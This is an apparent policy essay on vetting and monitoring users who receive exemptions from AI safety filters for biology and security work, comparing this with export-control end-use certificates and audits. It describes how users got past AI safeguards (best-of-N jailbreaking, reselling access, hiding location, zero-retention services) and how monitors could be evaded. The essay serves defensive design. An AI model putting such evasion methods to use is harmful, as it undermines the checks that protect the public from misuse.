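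GAO found problems again several years later. Starting in 2020, its auditors set up five shell companies in four states, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that the auditors used fraudulent licences to buy radioactive material from two American vendors. GAO recommended that vendors immediately start verifying such licences with the issuing authority, and that the NRC make licences harder to forge. The NRC proposed new rules in response.

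These tests are too small to give a failure rate, but they show two weaknesses. In the earlier test, a regulator gave a genuine licence to a company that did no real work. In the later one, sellers accepted false documents. An AI provider can guard against false documents fairly easily by confirming each certificate with its issuer and contacting referees through details it finds itself. A company with a genuine licence but no real work is harder to catch, because every document is authentic and somebody has to judge whether the business is real.

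### Institutions that vouch for their users

An AI company is badly placed to judge whether a virologist is genuine, but the virologist's university has probably interviewed, hired and trained them. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes using that knowledge to vet users of AI tools for biological design, such as models that generate new proteins. Software can't yet reliably identify which new proteins are dangerous, so under this scheme the provider would check whether it can trust the user.

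A researcher would apply through their institution, such as a university, a hospital research centre or a company's research division. The institution would confirm the person's identity and role, judge the proposed use and check government exclusion lists. The provider would keep a list of institutions whose checks it accepts. To qualify, an institution might show that it has a biosafety committee, government-funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a good record with the provider. The provider would require more for a tool that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. It would also screen the tool's output and monitor behaviour over time.

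The institution would have a reason to be careful, because all its researchers could lose access if it repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tool. Providers would also share lists of excluded people and institutions, so that those excluded couldn't switch to a competitor. Feldman and colleagues point to a precedent in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens in the United States. The government decides which pathogens to regulate and which people to bar, while registered laboratories control day-to-day access.

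Nobody has tested the proposal. Feldman and colleagues describe its main model, customer checks in finance, as proven, but in Global Shell Games, Findley and colleagues found that many of the firms responsible for such checks didn't make them. Unlike a formation agent, which earns a fee by approving a stranger, a university already knows its staff and could lose something it values. But Global Shell Games also found that agents complied best where governments regulated and audited them, so an AI provider that relies on universities should check a sample of their endorsements.

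Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution and that a genuine employee could misuse the tool slowly and carefully. They also accept that the scheme can't control models that people run on their own computers.

The proposal allows institutions to sponsor people outside them. A university could vet an independent researcher, apply on their behalf and take responsibility for their conduct. Feldman and colleagues add that a refusal to sponsor someone is itself a signal of risk. That inference is weak, because the university has little reason to sponsor outsiders. Suppose it has 500 researchers with access, all of whom would lose it if an outsider it had sponsored caused serious harm. Even if the university puts the chance of that at one in 10,000, it may gain nothing by taking the risk. It could sensibly refuse every outsider it doesn't already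 work with, including the honest ones.

### People without the usual proofs

Feldman and colleagues argue that people who have no institution and do no cutting-edge research have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic agent. Most designs are useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which normally requires an institution. The argument is fair for specialised biology tools, which they contrast with general-purpose language models. It is much weaker for computer security, where an independent researcher can do valuable work with a laptop, and for biologists who want a general model to help analyse data.

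Independent researchers, small firms and scientists in poorer countries can be fully qualified for an exemption and still lack the documents that a provider expects. Other evidence is often available:

| Applicant | Proof they may lack | What the provider could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent security researcher | An employer | Flaws found under their own name, confirmed by the software's maintainers |
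| New biotechnology firm | Years of trading, its own biosafety committee | A laboratory lease or research contract, confirmed by the other party |
| University scientist without an institutional AI account | An administrator to apply for them | A message from the department, along with published work |
| Scientist in a country without recognised certificates | A biosafety certificate | Confirmation from a health ministry, a scientific society or a foreign collaborator |

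A newcomer may have none of this evidence. For example, a young security researcher who needs the model to find their first serious flaw has no earlier finding to show. The provider can offer a narrower exemption instead of refusing. It might let the newcomer analyse malware but not write exploits, then widen the exemption after some months of ordinary use.

Scientists in poorer countries face several of these obstacles at once. The virologist who couldn't apply to OpenAI works in Taiwan, a rich economy, and universities with less money are even less likely to pay for an institutional account. A provider's list of trusted institutions will probably start with the ones it already knows. Feldman and colleagues suggest federally funded research as one criterion, which favours institutions in the United States. Yet a laboratory near an outbreak may most urgently need help with a new virus.

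*Global Shell Games* gives providers little reason to suspect that documents from poorer countries are less reliable. A customer had to approach about 12 agents in developing countries to find one who would skip the identity check, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in OECD countries complied significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens. These studies tested formation agents rather than laboratories, but their results are a warning against treating a country's wealth as evidence that its documents are reliable.

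A company that sells access to a leading model can afford to review unusual cases individually. If 2,000 people without standard documents applied each year and each case took two hours, the work would occupy two or three full-time reviewers, though they would need to understand biology or security and read several languages.

### Credentials that work with more than one provider

A portable credential would spare applicants from proving the same things to every provider. A trusted body, such as a university or a professional society, would check a person and issue a digitally signed statement, for example that the holder is a trained virologist. The holder could show it to any AI company, whose software would verify the signature and check that the issuer had not withdrawn the statement.

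Digital signatures would address the weakness in GAO's later test by making forged documents much harder to pass off. They wouldn't have helped in the earlier test, where a fake company held a genuine licence. Providers would still have to decide which issuers to trust, and if they accepted only famous universities, the people who most need a portable credential would be no better off. A regional scientific society that knows its members could do more for them.

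Separate credentials for identity, affiliation and work would be safer than a single credential, because these facts change at different rates. A person's identity rarely changes, but their affiliation credential should expire the day they leave a job. A scientist who moves from one vaccine company to another could then keep their proof of training and replace only their proof of employment.

Credential checks can reduce applicants' privacy. If a scientist shows the same credential to three AI companies, those companies could combine their records to see everything the scientist has asked them about dangerous pathogens. If the companies contacted the issuer each time someone used a credential, the issuer would learn which services its members use and how often.

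Cryptography can reduce these risks. A holder can prove a single fact, such as a current biosafety qualification, without revealing a name, and can use a different pseudonym with each company. But pseudonyms make it harder for providers to share a list of people they have excluded. As a compromise, only the issuer could know who is behind each pseudonym. A company that discovered serious misuse would report the pseudonym, and the issuer could withdraw the credential everywhere without telling anyone which other services the person had used. A false report would then cut off an innocent scientist from every provider, so the issuer should examine the evidence before it acts, perhaps suspending access only at the company that complained.

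## Binding the user to a stated purpose

Checks on an applicant can't show what the applicant will do next, so the provider also needs a commitment to a stated purpose. Export officials get this kind of commitment through end-use certificates.

### What the signer commits to

A typical American example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* (Form BIS-711), which the bureau estimates takes 15 minutes to complete. The foreign buyer ticks a box to show whether it will use the goods in its own factory, build them into a product, resell them locally, re-export them or do something else with them. It also describes its business and says how long it has dealt with the exporter. It certifies that the facts are true to the best of its knowledge, promises to report any change of plan, and agrees not to pass the goods on in ways that contradict the statement.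 The signer acknowledges that a false statement can lead to a fine, prison or exclusion from US exports.

eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the signer to be an official who personally knows the facts, can bind the company and controls what it does with the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't accept a bank or freight forwarder as the final recipient, and it doesn't treat a printed letterhead as evidence of who signed.

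Other certificates have different signers. The State Department's arms export rules, also in the eCFR, require Form DSP-83 for the most sensitive military equipment. Buyers under the STA licence exception sign a shorter statement, set out in eCFR's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*. For certain industrial chemicals also used in weapons, eCFR's *§ 745.2 End-Use Certificate reporting requirements under the Chemical Weapons Convention* requires a certificate from a government.

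| Document | When exporters need it | Who signs | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS-711 (or a letter with the same content) | Mainly for major military equipment that the Commerce Department controls | The recipient and the purchaser | The stated use; no resale that contradicts it |
| DSP-83 | Significant military equipment and classified articles | The recipient, the end user and the licence applicant, and sometimes the buyer's government | No transfer to anyone else without the State Department's written approval |
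| STA statement | Sales under that exception, unless the buyer is the government of a listed country | The recipient | No prohibited use, user or destination; records available to US officials |
| Chemical weapons certificate | Listed chemicals going to countries outside the Convention | The importing country's government | Only uses the Convention allows; no transfer to other users or uses |

A certificate cannot stop a buyer from misusing the goods, but a buyer who has signed one can't later claim that nobody explained the limits. If the buyer lied, investigators also have the false statement in writing. In its *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization STA FAQs*, BIS describes the purpose of the STA statement as education and record-keeping. British prosecutors recently secured convictions of an aviation salesman and a financier over arms deals that involved forged certificates,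 according to *Landmark UK Conviction*, an article by the compliance consultancy Comsure.

### How certificates fail

Some certificates are crude. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010) reproduces one that the government of Chad allegedly issued for a purchase of small arms. It has no official seal, names no exporter and leaves the space for a certificate number blank. A broker could have used it to support several applications in different countries.

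Other forgeries involve a network, such as one that Austria's Interior Ministry said supplied European machinery to Russian arms makers. According to Euromaidan Press' *Forged end-user certificates through eight countries*, the smugglers gave manufacturers forged certificates and hid the destination behind companies in places including Turkey, Hong Kong and Lithuania. A manufacturer that checked only its direct customer would have found a real company in a country it could lawfully supply.

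Genuine certificates can be just as misleading. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project on the arms trade, found that traffickers got many of their certificates from corrupt officials, some of whom had also arranged to confirm the documents if anyone asked.

In other cases, the document is authentic but the goods go somewhere other than the stated destination. In early 2005, officials in Bosnia received a Swiss import certificate covering 30,000 assault rifles. Bromley and Griffiths report that 4,272 of the rifles went to Switzerland. The European Union's military mission in Bosnia recorded 11,960 rifles going to Iraqi government forces under Swiss certificates. Under Swiss law, the importer had to report any unused part of a certificate before it expired. The broker cancelled the paperwork only after the shipments had left and the deadline had passed, and says someone else used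 the documents without his knowledge. British import licences supported an even larger set of transfers from Bosnia, at least one of which also ended up in Iraq.

The approved buyer can also keep the item but use it for a different purpose. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* treats this as diversion too. This kind of diversion may be the harder problem for AI, because the approved user would still be logged in to the approved account.

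The certificates in these cases failed in different ways, so a check that catches one kind of failure may miss another. The cases can't be used to estimate how often certificates fail, because researchers and prosecutors were looking for failures.

### Checks that don't depend on the buyer

A certificate is easier to trust when someone other than the buyer can confirm it. Sweden prints its own forms on banknote paper, and each exporter has its customer complete one. A signed copy reaches the Swedish licensing authority through Sweden's embassy in the buyer's country. BIS publishes a list of the foreign agencies that may issue the chemical certificates, so an exporter knows which office to contact. By September 2009, 47 of the 56 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had exchanged samples of their certificates and related documents, which makes an unfamiliar format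 easier to spot.

Checking a certificate with its issuer catches forgeries, but it wouldn't have caught the Swiss diversion, because the Swiss authorities had issued the certificate. Catching that diversion required comparing the number of rifles on the certificate with the number that arrived. The State Department can require this comparison for arms sales. The importing government first authenticates the buyer's declaration that it won't divert the goods, then later confirms the delivery. However, the Small Arms Survey found that the governments of the ten leading small arms exporters made too little use of delivery checks and largely neglected to monitor how buyers used the weapons.

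Criminals can forge the delivery confirmation as well. Prosecutors allege that a Bulgarian arms dealer named Mirchev tried to supply a Mexican drug cartel using a certificate that named Tanzania's army as the buyer. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, the network supported the certificate with a delivery confirmation falsely signed in the name of a senior defence official. A supplier could have guarded against this by contacting the defence ministry directly.

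UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, concludes that certificates work only alongside a risk assessment before the sale, verification of the documents and controls after shipment. Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Arms Trade Treaty Preventing Diversion Through End-Use and End-User Controls* that poorly implemented controls can contribute to diversion. For example, a convincing certificate may reassure a supplier that would otherwise have asked more questions.

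An AI provider can confirm a stated purpose with little effort, for example by phoning the vaccine company's head of research. But it can't copy the delivery check, because an answer appears at once on the screen of whoever is logged in. The nearest substitute is to compare the stated purpose with the account's later requests.

### The legal force of an AI applicant's answers

OpenAI's terms for biology researchers include something close to an end-use certificate. The customer must keep to its approved research, warrant that its answers on the application form are true, and promise to report changes. A false or misleading answer is a material breach of both the biology terms and the customer's main agreement with OpenAI, so a laboratory that lied about its virology could put the rest of its OpenAI service at risk.

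The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over a use of the exempt access that breached the terms. Government bodies that can't lawfully agree to this are excused. The indemnity gives a wealthy university a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it does little to deter a front company that has no money to pay.

These terms are stricter than the export form in one respect. A buyer who signs BIS-711 certifies the facts to the best of its knowledge. The person who submits OpenAI's form makes a similar declaration, but the customer also warrants that the information is correct "in all respects", so an honest mistake could be a breach. One clause asks the customer to report material changes, while another treats failure to report any change as a material breach. Under a literal reading of the second clause, a university could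 break its contract by forgetting to report a new telephone number. OpenAI would have little reason to enforce the clause that strictly, but a careful university lawyer may still hesitate to sign.

OpenAI requires the signer to have authority to act for the organisation and to have made reasonable enquiries. BIS also requires the signer to know the facts personally and control how the organisation uses the goods. At a university, a contracts officer may have the authority while the head of the laboratory has the knowledge, so an AI provider should ask both to sign.

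Anthropic asks security organisations to attest to their account controls, but it also enforces some of these controls itself. In its developer console, a workspace (a separate area for one team's work) stays inactive until its settings meet the programme's requirements. Anthropic can't use a software setting to check whether a testing firm did background checks on its staff, so it has to trust the attestation or ask for evidence.

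### How much deterrence a contract loses

Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime, unlike lying to obtain an export licence. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend access without a refund and pursue "all legal and equitable remedies", but its biology terms don't mention criminal penalties. Lying on the form might still be fraud in some places, and using the answers to build a weapon would be a crime whatever the user had written on the form.

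Suppose a small firm could earn $300,000 by secretly reselling its exempt access. If caught, it would lose an account worth $100,000 and pay $200,000 in damages. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost is only $60,000, so the scheme is profitable on average. At those penalties, the provider would have to catch the firm every time to cancel out the profit. If a director also went to prison in a quarter of the cases caught, each director would face a 5% chance of prison, and many would refuse that risk for any likely profit. A contract with the firm doesn't expose its directors to prison.

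The loss of deterrence is much smaller for other users. A university that depends on the model and on its own reputation already has strong reasons to tell the truth. Someone planning mass murder has accepted far worse risks than being charged with lying on a form. The criminal penalty matters most for people in between, such as a manager who would bend a rule for money or an employee who would misdescribe a project to avoid a delay.

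Criminal law is also weaker across borders. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but criminal cases depend on a Justice Department indictment and extradition. The owners of a front company in a country that won't extradite them have little more to fear from an export prosecution than from a breach of contract.

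A contract is still faster to enforce than a criminal law, because OpenAI can suspend a customer on its own judgement, while a prosecutor needs evidence that will stand up in court. A quick and likely suspension may deter a laboratory in the middle of a project more than a remote chance of prosecution.

A government could restore the missing penalty by making it an offence to lie to obtain an exemption. It should limit the offence to deliberate lies about facts that matter to the decision. If scientists feared prosecution for describing an experiment badly, some with lawful work would not apply.

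### Passing on access

Export rules still apply to an item after the first sale. Under State Department rules, a holder of American military equipment needs written approval to change its user, use or destination, unless an exemption applies. The exporter must print a notice of these limits on the invoice. A buyer who passes goods on under the STA exception must first get the same signed statement from the next recipient.

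Anthropic's separate approval for client work has a similar purpose but covers a service rather than each person who benefits from it. Under the arms rules, each client of a penetration testing firm with 40 clients would count as a new end user. Anthropic instead approves the managed service once, because the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. This resembles a narrower export rule for components, since in both cases the recipient gets a finished product with the controlled item inside. Under that rule, a foreign manufacturer can build some American parts into a weapon and send it to a NATO government without prior approval, as long as the parts aren't too sensitive or valuable and the manufacturer notifies the State Department within 30 days.

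The approach can fail if the client is dishonest. A criminal could hire a respectable testing firm to attack someone else's network, then receive a report describing how to get in. Anthropic asks a firm applying for managed service approval how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but its list of things to prepare doesn't include how the firm checks its clients. The firm could follow STA's example and get a signed statement from each client that it owns the systems or has the owner's permission. It should then confirm this with the owner, since a dishonest client could sign a false statement.

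Products that run on an exempt model are riskier than internal use because the firm's staff may not see each request. Anthropic therefore requires data retention for the constrained products it approves, though some customers can use the exemption internally without retention. Firms on the Team plan can't limit the exemption to certain users, so Anthropic tells them not to serve customers from an exempt account until it has approved the service. In the developer console, a firm can put client work in a separate workspace without the exemption.

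A user can also pass on the answers. Export law addresses this problem for technology and source code. Under the licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), someone who releases either to a foreign national within one country must give written notice of the limits on further disclosure, and those limits can't expire. An AI provider could likewise keep its limits in force after the exemption ends, since a scientist who leaves the programme still has the answers.

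However, a complete ban on sharing would defeat the purpose, because the vaccine company has to show regulators how it grows its virus, and its scientists will want to publish. A workable rule would let them share results with regulators, journals and the partners named in the application, but require new approval before they give outsiders a login or a tool that forwards questions to the model.

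### Comparing the stated use with the business

Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers of AI chips compare what a customer says it will do with what it appears to do for a living. They call this a line-of-business cross-check. It would work in three steps:

1. The customer declares its line of business, the work it will run on the chips and where it will use them, and acknowledges the prohibited uses.
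2. An auditor compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports, financial statements and other public records.
3. The auditor submits a form to BIS confirming that the declared use fits the business.

To limit the burden, the check could apply only to orders above a set size. If the export regulations covered cloud computing, providers could check their heavy users in the same way. For example, they would question a biology laboratory that used an unusual amount of computing power.

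Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, which on their scale means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. Such an adversary could set up or buy a company whose business explains the purchase. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend the check for countries where diversion is less likely, or as one of several checks. Their rating is a judgement, not a test result. BIS has no system yet for accrediting the auditors.

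The size threshold would work poorly for AI models. A large chip order is a useful warning sign, although Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the worst uses may not need exceptional computing power. With a model, one answer about growing a pathogen could pose more risk than a million lines of ordinary code. A provider should choose which applicants to check based on the type of task they want to unlock, even if they expect to make few requests.

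Within those limits, the check would work as a low-effort first screen. OpenAI already uses a simple version when it asks whether a biology project fits the institution's mission. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for an exemption and five are dishonest. Three of the five have built a front that fits their story, and two have not. If 3% of the honest applicants have recently moved into a new field, the check will flag about 30 of them, along with the two dishonest applicants who have no front. About 15 in 16 flagged applicants would be honest, so the provider should ask them to explain, for example with a research contract or the CV of a newly hired virologist, before it considers refusing them.

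The check is weakest against a dishonest scientist at a real institution, because a virology institute that asks for help with viruses will always pass. To catch that scientist, the provider has to compare the declaration with the scientist's actual requests, which a chip seller can't do. The declaration must be specific enough for that comparison. Almost any question about viruses fits "vaccine research", but a question about making a virus spread more easily doesn't fit "growing weakened influenza strains for a live vaccine".

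## Watching use after the exemption is granted

Export officials have compared declared purposes with actual use for decades, usually relying on shipping papers and an occasional visit. An AI provider has far more evidence, but some of its most cautious customers don't want it to keep copies of their requests.

### How officials follow up on exports

American exporters generally have to keep records of controlled sales for five years. When BIS looks into a sale, it asks the exporter for documents such as the licence, the invoice and the shipping papers. An officer then visits the foreign buyer to check that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised.

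BIS calls these visits end-use checks. It checks whether the buyer is genuine before anything ships (a pre-licence check) or looks for the goods afterwards (a post-shipment verification). BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the work.

Each check ends in one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the rules. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at the address it gave.

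BIS's summary of the 1,840 checks doesn't break them down by rating. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) does so for an earlier group, the 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so about 20% did not get a favourable rating.

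The State Department monitors weapons exports through its own programme, Blue Lantern. All exports under the arms regulations are subject to it, according to CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*, but officials check only a few hundred a year. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that they began more than 390 checks in the 2025 fiscal year and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavourable. In 2024 the share was more than one-third.

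### Why failed checks don't give a diversion rate

Officials look for suspicious sales to check, so they find more problems than they would in an average group of sales. Their findings therefore don't mean that buyers divert a quarter of American arms exports. The State Department compares the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entries, and BIS looks for goods that someone might forward to Russia.

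Suppose a country exports 100,000 shipments, of which 1,000 look suspicious. Officials check 500 of the suspicious ones and find that buyers diverted 100, or 20%. If buyers diverted one in 1,000 of the ordinary shipments, the rate for all exports would be about 0.3%. If they diverted one in 50, it would be about 2.2%. The officials would find the same 20% in both cases because they checked no ordinary shipments.

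Many failed checks don't show that the buyer diverted the goods. The most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result in 2025 was refusal to cooperate (55 cases). In another 20 cases, officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in five the buyer lacked secure storage. Some of these buyers may have diverted goods, but others may only have kept poor records. A buyer can also pass a check and then resell the goods a month later.

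The rates can change because officials choose sales to check in different ways. The inspector general's staff interviewed the eight BIS specialists who selected the Russia-related checks. One looked for sales up to 12 months old, another went back five years, and most didn't know or use the bureau's main guidelines. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance. BIS replied that a failure rate of almost 20% shows that the checks work. That rate shows that officers find violators, but it doesn't measure how many they miss.

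A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. Over five years, American companies made about 9.3 million exports there, and BIS selected 642 shipments for verification, or one for every 14,600 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The objection is fair, but with so few checks, each one matters. BIS's managers learned from the auditors that officers had never carried out 23 of the 642 checks and that another 76 had stayed open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year.

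An AI provider could add random checks to avoid the problem with targeted ones. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions from exempt accounts and found no misuse, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all sessions from those accounts involved misuse they would recognise.

### Penalties, and a reason to own up

When BIS finds a violation, it can send a warning letter, impose a fine or issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in exports that the bureau controls. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS sent 455 warning letters, completed 53 administrative cases and issued 29 denial orders against parties already convicted in court. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. In February 2026, it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for selling chipmaking equipment to a listed company.

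BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close one of these cases, and it had closed only seven of the 290 it opened on Russia and Belarus during the audit period.

Exporters can shorten the process by reporting their own violations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security usually treats a voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce the penalty, so a company that discovers an illegal shipment has a reason to report it. OpenAI already requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse, but a laboratory that expects to lose its access may be tempted to stay quiet. AI providers could offer a similar incentive by promising that a customer who promptly reports a lost key or a dishonest employee will normally keep its exemption.

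### What a provider can learn from its logs

A log of requests lets a provider find misuse that can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier that judges each prompt separately may miss the pattern, but it is obvious to anyone who sees the whole series. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests.

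This is Anthropic's main reason for keeping prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read them. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

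Alarms on an exempt account have to allow for its approved work, since an ordinary alarm for exploit writing would go off constantly at a penetration testing firm. Feldman and colleagues, who propose that institutions vouch for biologists, give a similar example. A researcher who has declared work on influenza vaccines may produce designs that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer would let the work continue. But the reviewer should investigate if the same designs come from someone who has declared a study of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

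They would also add up weak signals over time and investigate only when the total passes a threshold. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts each trigger an average of one false alarm a month, at random. If every alarm led to a review, reviewers would look at about 630 accounts a month. If they waited for five alarms in a month, they would look at about four, and would still catch about 71% of dishonest accounts that averaged six alarms a month. Real alarms come in bursts, for example when a scientist starts a new experiment, so more honest accounts would reach the threshold than this example suggests. Some requests are also too dangerous to leave unreviewed until a fifth alarm.

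If a provider keeps text for only thirty days, it may miss a gradual change in a laboratory's questions over a year, because each month may look much like the one before. The provider could keep a count of the types of task in each account after it deletes the text, then compare the latest counts with the original declaration.

### Fewer users, shorter-lived keys and quick withdrawal

The limits of 75 and 25 users in Anthropic's higher security tiers make monitoring easier, because a reviewer can learn what a small team normally does. Anthropic also advises customers to keep each tier in a separate workspace or role and to exempt only staff who need it. But user limits don't cap how many requests each person can send, particularly through automated agents, so the provider also has to watch request volume.

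Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the company had replaced its keys every seven days, as Anthropic's security programme requires, the stolen key would have stopped working within a week, though the thieves might then have stolen its replacement.

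A week is still a long time for a fast attacker. In another intrusion, criminals took about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers require customers to turn off API keys. Anthropic recommends having each program prove where it is running and receive a temporary credential.

If monitoring finds a violation, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an exemption at its sole discretion. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million account bans in the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of account and violation, so it doesn't show how many exempt users lost access.

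Withdrawing an exemption quickly can stop an attack, but may also interrupt an honest experiment. Feldman and colleagues would require a person to review the evidence before the provider suspends anyone. In an emergency, the provider could instead restore the ordinary filters at once, have a person review the decision soon afterwards, and let the user appeal. OpenAI does something similar when individual members of its security programme fail to set up a hardware key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, from September 2026, those members could still use ChatGPT but went back to the standard level of access.

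### Customers who can't share their data

Banks, law firms and drug companies often insist on zero data retention, which means the provider discards each request after analysing it. Strict rules may govern who can read privileged legal documents or reports on a drug's safety. A company that adds a new data supplier may also have to notify its customers and change its contracts.

Under zero retention, a classifier can still block a request, but the provider can't look back over many requests. Anthropic therefore requires retention in its security programme unless the customer already has an exemption from the retention rule for Fable or Mythos. This requirement can exclude a bank's security team, even though the programme is meant for such defenders.

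Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a monitoring system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies. The customer can store the monitored data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. They send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the data.

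Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* already lists the system among its data arrangements, but the guidance for the security programme still describes general availability as a future step.

The system should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login, and its staff can find out faster than Anthropic whether the employee was travelling that day. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to assign people to review the alerts, which may be hard for a small biotechnology firm.

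A dishonest customer, such as a front company, would learn from the warning that the monitoring had flagged it and could change its behaviour. One group of banks that helped with the design mentions conditions under which a person may look at the data. There may therefore be some way to involve Anthropic, but the announcement doesn't explain it.

OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers. OpenAI could then question a customer whose use looks suspicious, but it would not have read the prompts or answers behind the signal.

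Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. As a compromise, Anthropic could let an exempt customer have the first two but require that Anthropic's reviewers see serious warnings. Some banks and law firms would have to refuse that condition and would need a narrower exemption.

### The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed

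In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible bioweapons-related research. It banned the accounts it found. The cases show that a provider can learn a lot from its logs but still be uncertain about much of what it sees.

| Subject of the research | How the user reached Claude | What happened to the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a mosquito-borne virus, planned at a military institute | A platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists | The classifier blocked the original grant application; Claude later helped edit related documents |
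| How bird flu adapts to mammals | American servers that hid the user's location | The classifiers kept the work on weaker models, which gave limited help |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | An account that resold access to more than a dozen customers | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of animal venoms, with medical aims | An account that evaded regional limits | Largely allowed |
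| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Accounts that broke the rules on supported regions | Largely allowed |

Anthropic did not establish that any of these people wanted to build a weapon. It calls them working scientists and says it is not claiming they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. All five projects could also have served medicine or public health. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which looks suspicious, but scientists in a state programme can have other reasons for secrecy.

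Some descriptions of the cases are stronger than the evidence supports. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication and called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the virus research at the military institute "was meant to be weaponised".

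Anthropic could close the accounts without settling that question, because the users had evaded its limits on where people may use Claude. It gives this evasion as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases.

None of the five cases, as Anthropic describes them, involved a verified exemption. The users had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos, and Anthropic only announced its exemption programme for biologists the same month. The cases are therefore evidence of how people get around ordinary controls, not of how often approved users misuse an exemption.

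A user's scientific standing doesn't establish their purpose. The bird flu researcher worked at an institution Anthropic considered credible, and might have passed a check of profession and employer in a country where the company offers its service. A user can also sincerely misstate the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal.

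Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. It separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The company concludes that it needs both trusted access programmes and data retention, but the cases support retention more strongly. Investigators found the resellers by connecting activity across accounts, and the first platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Withdrawing that platform's access achieved little by itself, since the operator returned within days under new identities. A shared list of banned users might have missed the operator for the same reason.

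### Four ways an exemption can fail

An exemption can go wrong because the applicant lied, because an employee of an honest company misuses it, because someone else gets into the account, or because honest work changes. Each calls for a different check. The vaccine company could encounter all of them:

| Failure | Example | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest applicant | The company is a front and has no laboratory | Evidence of real work before approval, then comparison of requests with the stated business | A front that asks only what its story would explain |
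| Insider | A production scientist starts asking about toxins | Permissions limited to each person's job, and a warning to the employer | Someone whose job already covers the dangerous questions |
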